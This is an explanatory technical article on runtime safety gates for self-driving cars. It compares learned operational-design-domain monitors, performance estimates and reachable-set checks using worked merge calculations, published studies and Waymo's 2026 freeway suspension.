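Engineers may not know which conditions make a learned policy fail. It might cope with heavy rain but fail in low sun, or fail only when low sun and a wet road occur together. *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (Torfah et al., 2022) presents a framework in which software tests the policy to learn its operational design domain (ODD), defined here as the conditions in which using the learned component does not endanger the system. A monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether the car is about to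 leave the ODD.

The framework treats the driving system as a black box, so it needs only the system's behaviour and not its internal workings. It improves the monitor through *counterexample-guided refinement*, which in general works like this:

1. Run the system under many conditions and record when it becomes unsafe.
2. Train a monitor to predict those cases from what the car can observe.
3. Search for a run in which the monitor is wrong.
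4. Add that run to the training data and repeat, until the search finds no more errors.

The word "monitorable" in the title means that the car must be able to check the limits while driving. A simulator has the exact position of a pedestrian behind a parked van, but the car doesn't, so it couldn't check a limit that depends on that position. The monitor may have to use an indirect sign, such as the van, and will then raise more false alarms.

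Torfah and colleagues evaluated the framework on a case study in automated driving. One case study can show that the learning works, but a search that finds no errors doesn't prove there are none. The search may not have covered the conditions that cause errors, and the simulator may not reproduce the glare or spray that makes the policy fail on a real road.

Test results can also make an existing warning more useful. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) combines failure rates measured before release with evidence collected during the drive. As an invented example, suppose a warning appears in 80% of stretches where the policy is about to fail and in 5% of the others. If the policy fails in 1% of stretches on dry days, the chance of failure after a warning is 14%. If it fails in 20% of stretches on rainy nights, the chance after the same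 warning is 80%. A car could reasonably continue with extra care in the first case and hand over control in the second.

These ways of setting a limit respond to different problems, as three events on a motorway show.

| Event | Limit from remaining capability | Limit from a possible safe stop | Limit learned in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range sensor fails | Lower speed | No change if the stopping system still works | Reacts only if the simulations included such faults |
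| Hard shoulder ends | No change | Closes the road if stopping in the lane is too dangerous | No change if the policy still drives well |
| Low sun confuses the policy | No change if the sensors report no fault | No change | Closes the road if the simulations reproduced the glare |

A car could apply all three limits and drive itself only where every one allows it. This would catch more problems but also raise more false alarms. Unlike the other two, the learned limit is an estimate of the policy's performance in a set of conditions, so it has to be learned again whenever the policy changes.

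### Waymo's freeway pause

People rather than software imposed the best-known recent restriction of an ODD. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, had been offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that was closed for construction. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

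On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. It covers Waymo's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Its cars still run on city streets, and it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel as a fallback, which widens the conditions in which the cars may drive.

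This was the second pause of the year. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports 13 earlier cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May alone. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled thousands of cars in June for a software fix, and began returning to freeways on 29 July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The fix was evidently not enough, since Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, these counts don't show whether the fix reduced the rate of incidents.

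Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its cars. The temporary remedy is to disable freeway driving while the company works on a permanent one. On 30 November, Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that the cars were still off the freeways. The DMV has given no date for their return and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

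Waymo filed a second recall on the same day for a different fault. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions at a junction and something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had repaired the fault before filing, with an update it finished on 6 November, and didn't have to take the cars off any roads.

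A permissible set based on the car's motion would probably not have kept these cars out of the construction zones. Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents involved a collision or an injury. A car in an empty closed lane has plenty of room to brake, so it is in a recoverable state until a worker or a machine gets close. The error was that the car was in a closed lane at all, which a stopping-distance rule doesn't detect.

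An ODD that excludes closed lanes wouldn't have been enough either, because the cars did not reliably respond to the closures. They may have left the permitted area without detecting it, as Brettin and colleagues describe, although they could also have detected the cones and signs and misjudged what to do. The regulator banned the cars from freeways, a limit that doesn't depend on either ability because any car with a map can identify a freeway. The ban also rules out every freeway trip that would never have met a construction zone, which is presumably most of them.

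## Performance estimates and reachable sets compared on one merge

Even when a car is allowed to use a motorway, its software must determine at every moment whether the learned policy should keep driving. Suppose the car has just merged 12 metres behind another car, the leader, and both are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A gate based on a performance estimate and one based on reachable sets can give different results for this gap, and the designers can change either result by changing one number.

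### One gap, several verdicts

The short counterfactual check uses Hart and Knoll's settings. A leader that brakes at 2 m/s² for one second ends up ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 metre behind where it would have been at constant speed, so 11 metres remain even if the car doesn't react. The gap is larger if the leader holds its speed or accelerates. No collision occurs in any of the three worlds, so the policy may drive.

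The worst-case check lets the leader brake at up to 8 m/s² until it stops. The car reacts after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres while reacting and 15²/(2 × 4) = 28.125 while braking, and the leader stops in 15²/(2 × 8) = 14.0625. The gap must therefore be at least

7.5 + 28.125 − 14.0625 ≈ 21.6 metres

so the check fails. If the car can also brake at 8 m/s², the two braking distances cancel out. Only the 7.5 metres of reaction distance remain, and the check passes.

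| Check | Leader brakes at | Car brakes at | Result with a 12 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, 1 s | 2 m/s² | No reaction | Passes, 11 m left |
| Counterfactual, 1 s | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | Passes, 8.5 m left |
| Counterfactual, 3 s | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | Fails, crash after 2.1 s |
| Counterfactual, 3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | Passes, 4.5 m left |
| Worst case | Up to 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | Fails, needs 21.6 m |
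| Worst case | Up to 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | Passes, needs 7.5 m |
| Worst case | Up to 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | Passes, needs 7.5 m |

Adding hard braking to the one-second check doesn't change its result, because the crash happens after that second ends. A longer simulation shows the car hitting the stationary leader at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). Both approaches' results depend on their assumptions, and they agree when given the same braking, the same reaction time and enough simulated time.

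Small changes are enough to reverse the result of the worst-case check. With the lead car's braking limit at 8 m/s², the check passes only if the car can brake at about 6.1 m/s² or more, which a wet road may not allow. Even with strong brakes, it fails if the reaction time exceeds 0.8 seconds.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use a slightly stricter formula, which also lets the car accelerate at a_acc during the reaction time ρ:

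d = v·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v + ρ·a_acc)²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f)

Here v and v_f are the speeds of the car and the leader, and a and a_f are their braking rates. The extra terms matter for a gate because the policy may be accelerating when the fallback takes over. An acceleration of 2 m/s² raises the required gap from 21.6 to 25.7 metres with weak brakes, and from 7.5 to 9.7 metres with strong brakes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a higher limit on the leader's braking makes the model more reliable but the car more defensive. With no limit, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and, if its brakes were weak, keep 35.6 metres away. The researchers want regulators to set these values.

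### What a pass means

A performance estimate supports a claim about what will probably happen, while a reachable set excludes every collision within stated limits:

estimate: P(no collision) ≥ 1 − ε

reachable set: no collision for any behaviour within the limits

Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, use a probabilistic constraint to plan lane changes for lorries in dense traffic. They argue that allowing for every possible behaviour makes a vehicle too cautious when some behaviours are very unlikely. But the accepted risk depends on whether ε applies to each time step or to the whole manoeuvre. A 1% risk at each of ten steps can add up to 10% over the manoeuvre.

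*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for learned components, and proposes statistical guarantees instead. A reachable-set gate avoids this difficulty because its designers prove a property of the fallback rather than the policy. That proof still depends on conditions. For example, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the rule for following another car, provided that the car behind responds as required whenever the gap becomes too short. A car with weaker brakes than the formula assumes doesn't meet that condition.

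The two approaches also differ in how well they fit real traffic. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) survey safety testing before release in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*. They judge that formal methods can cover every scenario in a model, but that their models are less realistic than the simulations used for sampling. They also expect formal methods to need less rework after a software change. The same applies to gates, since a new policy usually needs a newly tested performance estimate, while a reachable-set check remains valid if the car and its fallback stay the same.

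### Timing, false alarms and dependence on other parts

The worst-case check triggers a switch before anything has gone wrong, because 12 metres is already too close for a car with weak brakes. In the crash in the table, a one-second counterfactual check cannot trigger a switch until about 1.1 seconds after the leader starts braking. If a fallback then immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the car stops with about 0.6 metres to spare. A delay of a tenth of a second would use up that margin.

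Acting early causes more false alarms. Even with weak brakes and a 12-metre gap, the car can stop in time if the leader brakes at up to about 4.8 m/s². If one leader in 1,000 brakes harder than that, 999 of every 1,000 refusals are unnecessary. A designer who wants to rule out the one remaining case may still consider those refusals correct.

The worst-case calculation for following distance takes little computing time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues check each nearby car separately, so ten cars take about ten times as long as one. Computing time rises much faster for counterfactual worlds that cover every combination of behaviours, and for reachable sets that describe how two vehicles interact.

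If the detector misses the leader, both checks pass. A reachable set can at least allow for measurement errors of a known size. Suppose the sensors measure the leader's speed as 15 m/s when it is really 14. With strong brakes, the required gap is then 9.3 metres instead of 7.5, and a check that allows for this error would use the larger figure. An estimate based on camera images, like the alarm that Sinha and colleagues used, may detect that the vision system is working badly even when it can't identify what is missing.

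The fallback directly affects the result of a reachable-set check, as the two braking rates show. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) tested several methods on a simulated highway with a sudden patch of black ice. At 10 m/s, every design with a single fallback failed in at least 14% of trials, while the main method, which could choose among several manoeuvres, never failed. Having several manoeuvres wasn't enough by itself, since another version of the method that also had them failed in 34% of trials. A fallback that can recover from fewer states also restricts the policy more, as on Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot.

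A counterfactual estimate of the policy alone doesn't include the fallback controller, so the gate can switch too late for the fallback to brake.

### Refusing safe gaps and missing dangerous futures

Reachable sets can make a car too cautious to merge. The car needs a safe distance both in front and behind. If it is 5 metres long and the driver behind has the same weak brakes and reaction time, it needs a space of 21.6 + 5 + 21.6, or about 48 metres. With strong brakes, 20 metres would be enough. In the dense traffic of Hart's thesis, where cars travel at about 10 m/s with 7 to 12 metres between them, the car would need 15 metres even with strong brakes, so it would have to wait for someone to make room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves reject a rule that lets a car merge only if nobody else has to adjust, because it would block traffic.

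But a reachable-set gate only has to check that the car will still have a safe way out after the next step, not that the whole merge will be safe. The car can move towards the line, check whether the other driver makes room, and move back if not, much as people do.

How the reachable set is calculated also affects how cautiously the car drives. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) compare two methods in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. A planner that avoids the other car's whole forward reachable set does not account for its own ability to react later. A backward calculation includes those reactions, so it rules out fewer states. With either method, the car still needs a sufficient gap once it has crossed the line.

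Sampled futures have the opposite weakness, because they can omit a dangerous one. If one leader in 1,000 brakes dangerously hard, a random sample of 40 futures will include no such leader about 96% of the time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a simulator can be accurate for one policy and wrong for the next. Once in 100 million times, a new policy might make a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

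Designers can partly solve this by putting hard braking on a fixed list of cases instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample. A worst-case check can also leave out the important case. If the car ahead runs into a stationary lorry, it decelerates much faster than the assumed limit of 8 m/s², so a following car that keeps the required 7.5 metres may still hit it.

### Tests on the same scenarios

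No published study appears to have tested a gate based on performance estimates against one based on reachable sets with the same learned policy and fallback. A similar comparison involves the DCP planner from Zhou and colleagues, which drove much faster than a planner that avoided everywhere other vehicles could physically reach. Neither planner collided. This result favours the performance estimate, but the other planner didn't use traffic rules to limit its reachable sets.

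*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues, 2020) is the nearest direct comparison, although it involved no learned policy. The study simulated a car travelling at 27 m/s among five others on a three-lane motorway. A probabilistic planner had to keep the car outside a safety area around each other vehicle with at least 80% probability at each step. A reachable-set planner avoided everywhere the other vehicles could legally go. The combined system took the probabilistic planner's next action only if a fail-safe trajectory would still exist afterwards.

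In the emergency scenario, one car braked to a stop, another swerved into the middle lane to avoid it, and the car ahead slowed down. The cost in the table penalises strong or abrupt control and differences from the desired speed, so lower is better.

| Planner | Ordinary traffic | Cost | Emergency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic alone | Overtakes | 11.3 | Collides | – |
| Reachable sets alone | Never overtakes | 40,300 | Safe, never overtakes | 42,800 |
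| Combined | Overtakes | 11.3 | Returns to its lane, overtakes later | 33,400 |

The study is stronger evidence for combining the two planners than for preferring either one. Brüdigam and colleagues chose the emergency to make the probabilistic planner crash, and they say that even very unlikely behaviour usually doesn't cause a crash. They also didn't design the reachable-set planner to plan overtaking, so its slow driving is partly due to their design and isn't a necessary result of using reachable sets.

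The combined system completed another 1,000 random runs of 25 seconds without a collision, but the other cars in those runs kept their speed and lane. The two calculations took 0.26 seconds on average in ordinary traffic, but the car needed a new command every 0.2 seconds. If the calculations finished late, the car could follow its stored fail-safe trajectory.

### Choosing within a safe limit

A combined design can use reachable sets to set the outer limit and a performance estimate to choose within it:

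take the action with the highest performance estimate among those after which a fail-safe trajectory still exists

Suppose the car in the merge has strong brakes and its policy proposes three plans: close the gap to 6 metres, keep it at 12, or widen it to 25. The reachable-set check excludes the first plan, however high its performance estimate, because the car needs a gap of at least 7.5 metres. The car can then use the performance estimate to choose between the other two. It might keep the gap at 12 metres if another driver would probably cut into the longer one.

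Leung and colleagues tested a similar idea on a full-size research car. The car started beside a virtual car that a person drove with a joystick, and the two had to swap lanes. The system used a safety value V, the smallest distance in metres that would remain between the cars if the other driver tried to cause a crash and the research car did its best to avoid it. When V fell to 0.05, the controller allowed only steering and acceleration that would keep a crash avoidable. Within that limit, it kept the car as close as possible to the planner's path.

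This was nearly as safe as switching to the strongest avoidance manoeuvre, which often caused heavy braking and sharp swerves, and almost as smooth as having no safety layer. But V fell below zero with every controller, so the guarantee did not hold. In the model, steering was instant, but moving it from one extreme to the other actually took about two seconds. Starting to intervene above V = 0.5 might have left enough time for the steering, but would have prevented the car from swapping lanes even beside a cooperative driver. Calculating the set for just two cars took about 70 hours.

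Reachable sets can also help a car delay a decision. In *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025), a learned predictor forecasts several possible movements for each road user. The car prepares a plan for each group of similar forecasts, but all the plans begin with the same actions. The car uses reachable sets to calculate how long it can follow these shared actions without ruling out any of the plans. After a merge, it could ease off slightly, then brake or close the gap once the intention of the vehicle ahead becomes clearer. The protection covers only the movements that the predictor forecasts, so it is narrower than a worst-case guarantee.

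In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) combine the two controllers' commands instead of choosing one. With the combined command, a small remote-controlled car left its track 60% less often than with the learned controller alone. They recommend combining commands only where occasional violations are tolerable. In traffic, the combined command would need its own check, like SAH-Drive's averaged paths.

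The following table sets these combined designs beside the main cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Kind of gate | Behaviour covered | Time ahead | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Knoll | Estimate | One nearby car at a time, three accelerations | 1 s | Collisions fell from 48% to 0% |
| Zhou and colleagues (UBRL) | Estimate | Traffic like the training data | Rest of the crossing | Beat the conventional planner throughout training |
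| Liang and colleagues (SRP) | Estimate | Situations like recorded failures | About 2 s | Caught 69–72% of failures, with no fallback attached |
| Le Large and colleagues (Mosaic) | Path check and score | Others keep a constant velocity | 2 s for the check | At-fault collisions fell from 25 to 16 |
| Musau and colleagues | Reachable set | Opponents keep speed and direction | 1 s | Vision network's crashes fell from 41 to 12 in 60 runs |
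| Lin and colleagues (SanDRA) | Reachable set | Every movement within assumed limits | Planning period | No crashes when using predicted sets |
| Kojchev and colleagues | Reachable set | Disturbances up to a bound | A fixed number of steps | Detected a truck's steering fault in time |
| Sinha and colleagues | Both | Disturbances and position errors up to a bound | Until a safe state | Aircraft stayed on the runway with a 10% limit on missed alarms |
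| Brüdigam and colleagues | Both | Legal movements within assumed limits | 2 s, then a safe stop | Avoided a crash and still overtook |
| Leung and colleagues | Both | Anything one other car might do | No fixed limit | Nearly as safe as switching, and smoother |

### When a safe switch ruins the trip

Suppose the car must make another lane change to leave the motorway at an exit 400 metres ahead. At 15 m/s, it has about 27 seconds to do so. If the gate switches to a fallback that keeps the car in its lane, the car may stay safe throughout but will miss its exit.

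*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, which Tsai and Hariri published in June 2026, treats such a failure as something the gate should predict. The gate receives the trip's required checkpoints, its destination, any forbidden areas and the remaining fuel budget. It accepts a command only if, at each of the next H steps,

predicted state ∈ (safe states) ∩ (states from which the car can still complete the trip)

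Tsai and Hariri tested this on a simulated highway by inserting faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or waste its budget. They ran each method 108 times.

| Method | Trips completed | Runs with a trip fault detected |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex gate for local safety | 44% | 0% |
| Look-ahead gate for local safety | 48% | 0% |
| Gate for local safety and the trip | 73% | 59% |

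The zeros are expected because the local gates had no information about the trip. The experiment therefore shows that a gate needs this information, not that local safety checks work badly. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a learned policy issued the commands. The policy completed 28% of trips alone, 25% with a local Simplex gate and 75% with the trip-level gate.

Extending the prediction horizon from one step to four reduced the gate's switches to the fallback from about 17 per run to about five, and raised the share of trips the car completed from 52% to 72%. Musau and colleagues found that a longer horizon increased interventions with their race car, because its reachable sets grew with the horizon. The trip-level gate follows a single predicted future, so its uncertainty doesn't grow in this way. An early correction can also prevent several later ones.

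Predicting further ahead can't make up for a weak fallback. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed trips, and the fallback had taken control at some point in all of them. In 24 of the trips, the car also violated local safety, most often in dense traffic. The gate had usually detected the problem, but the fallback could not solve it.
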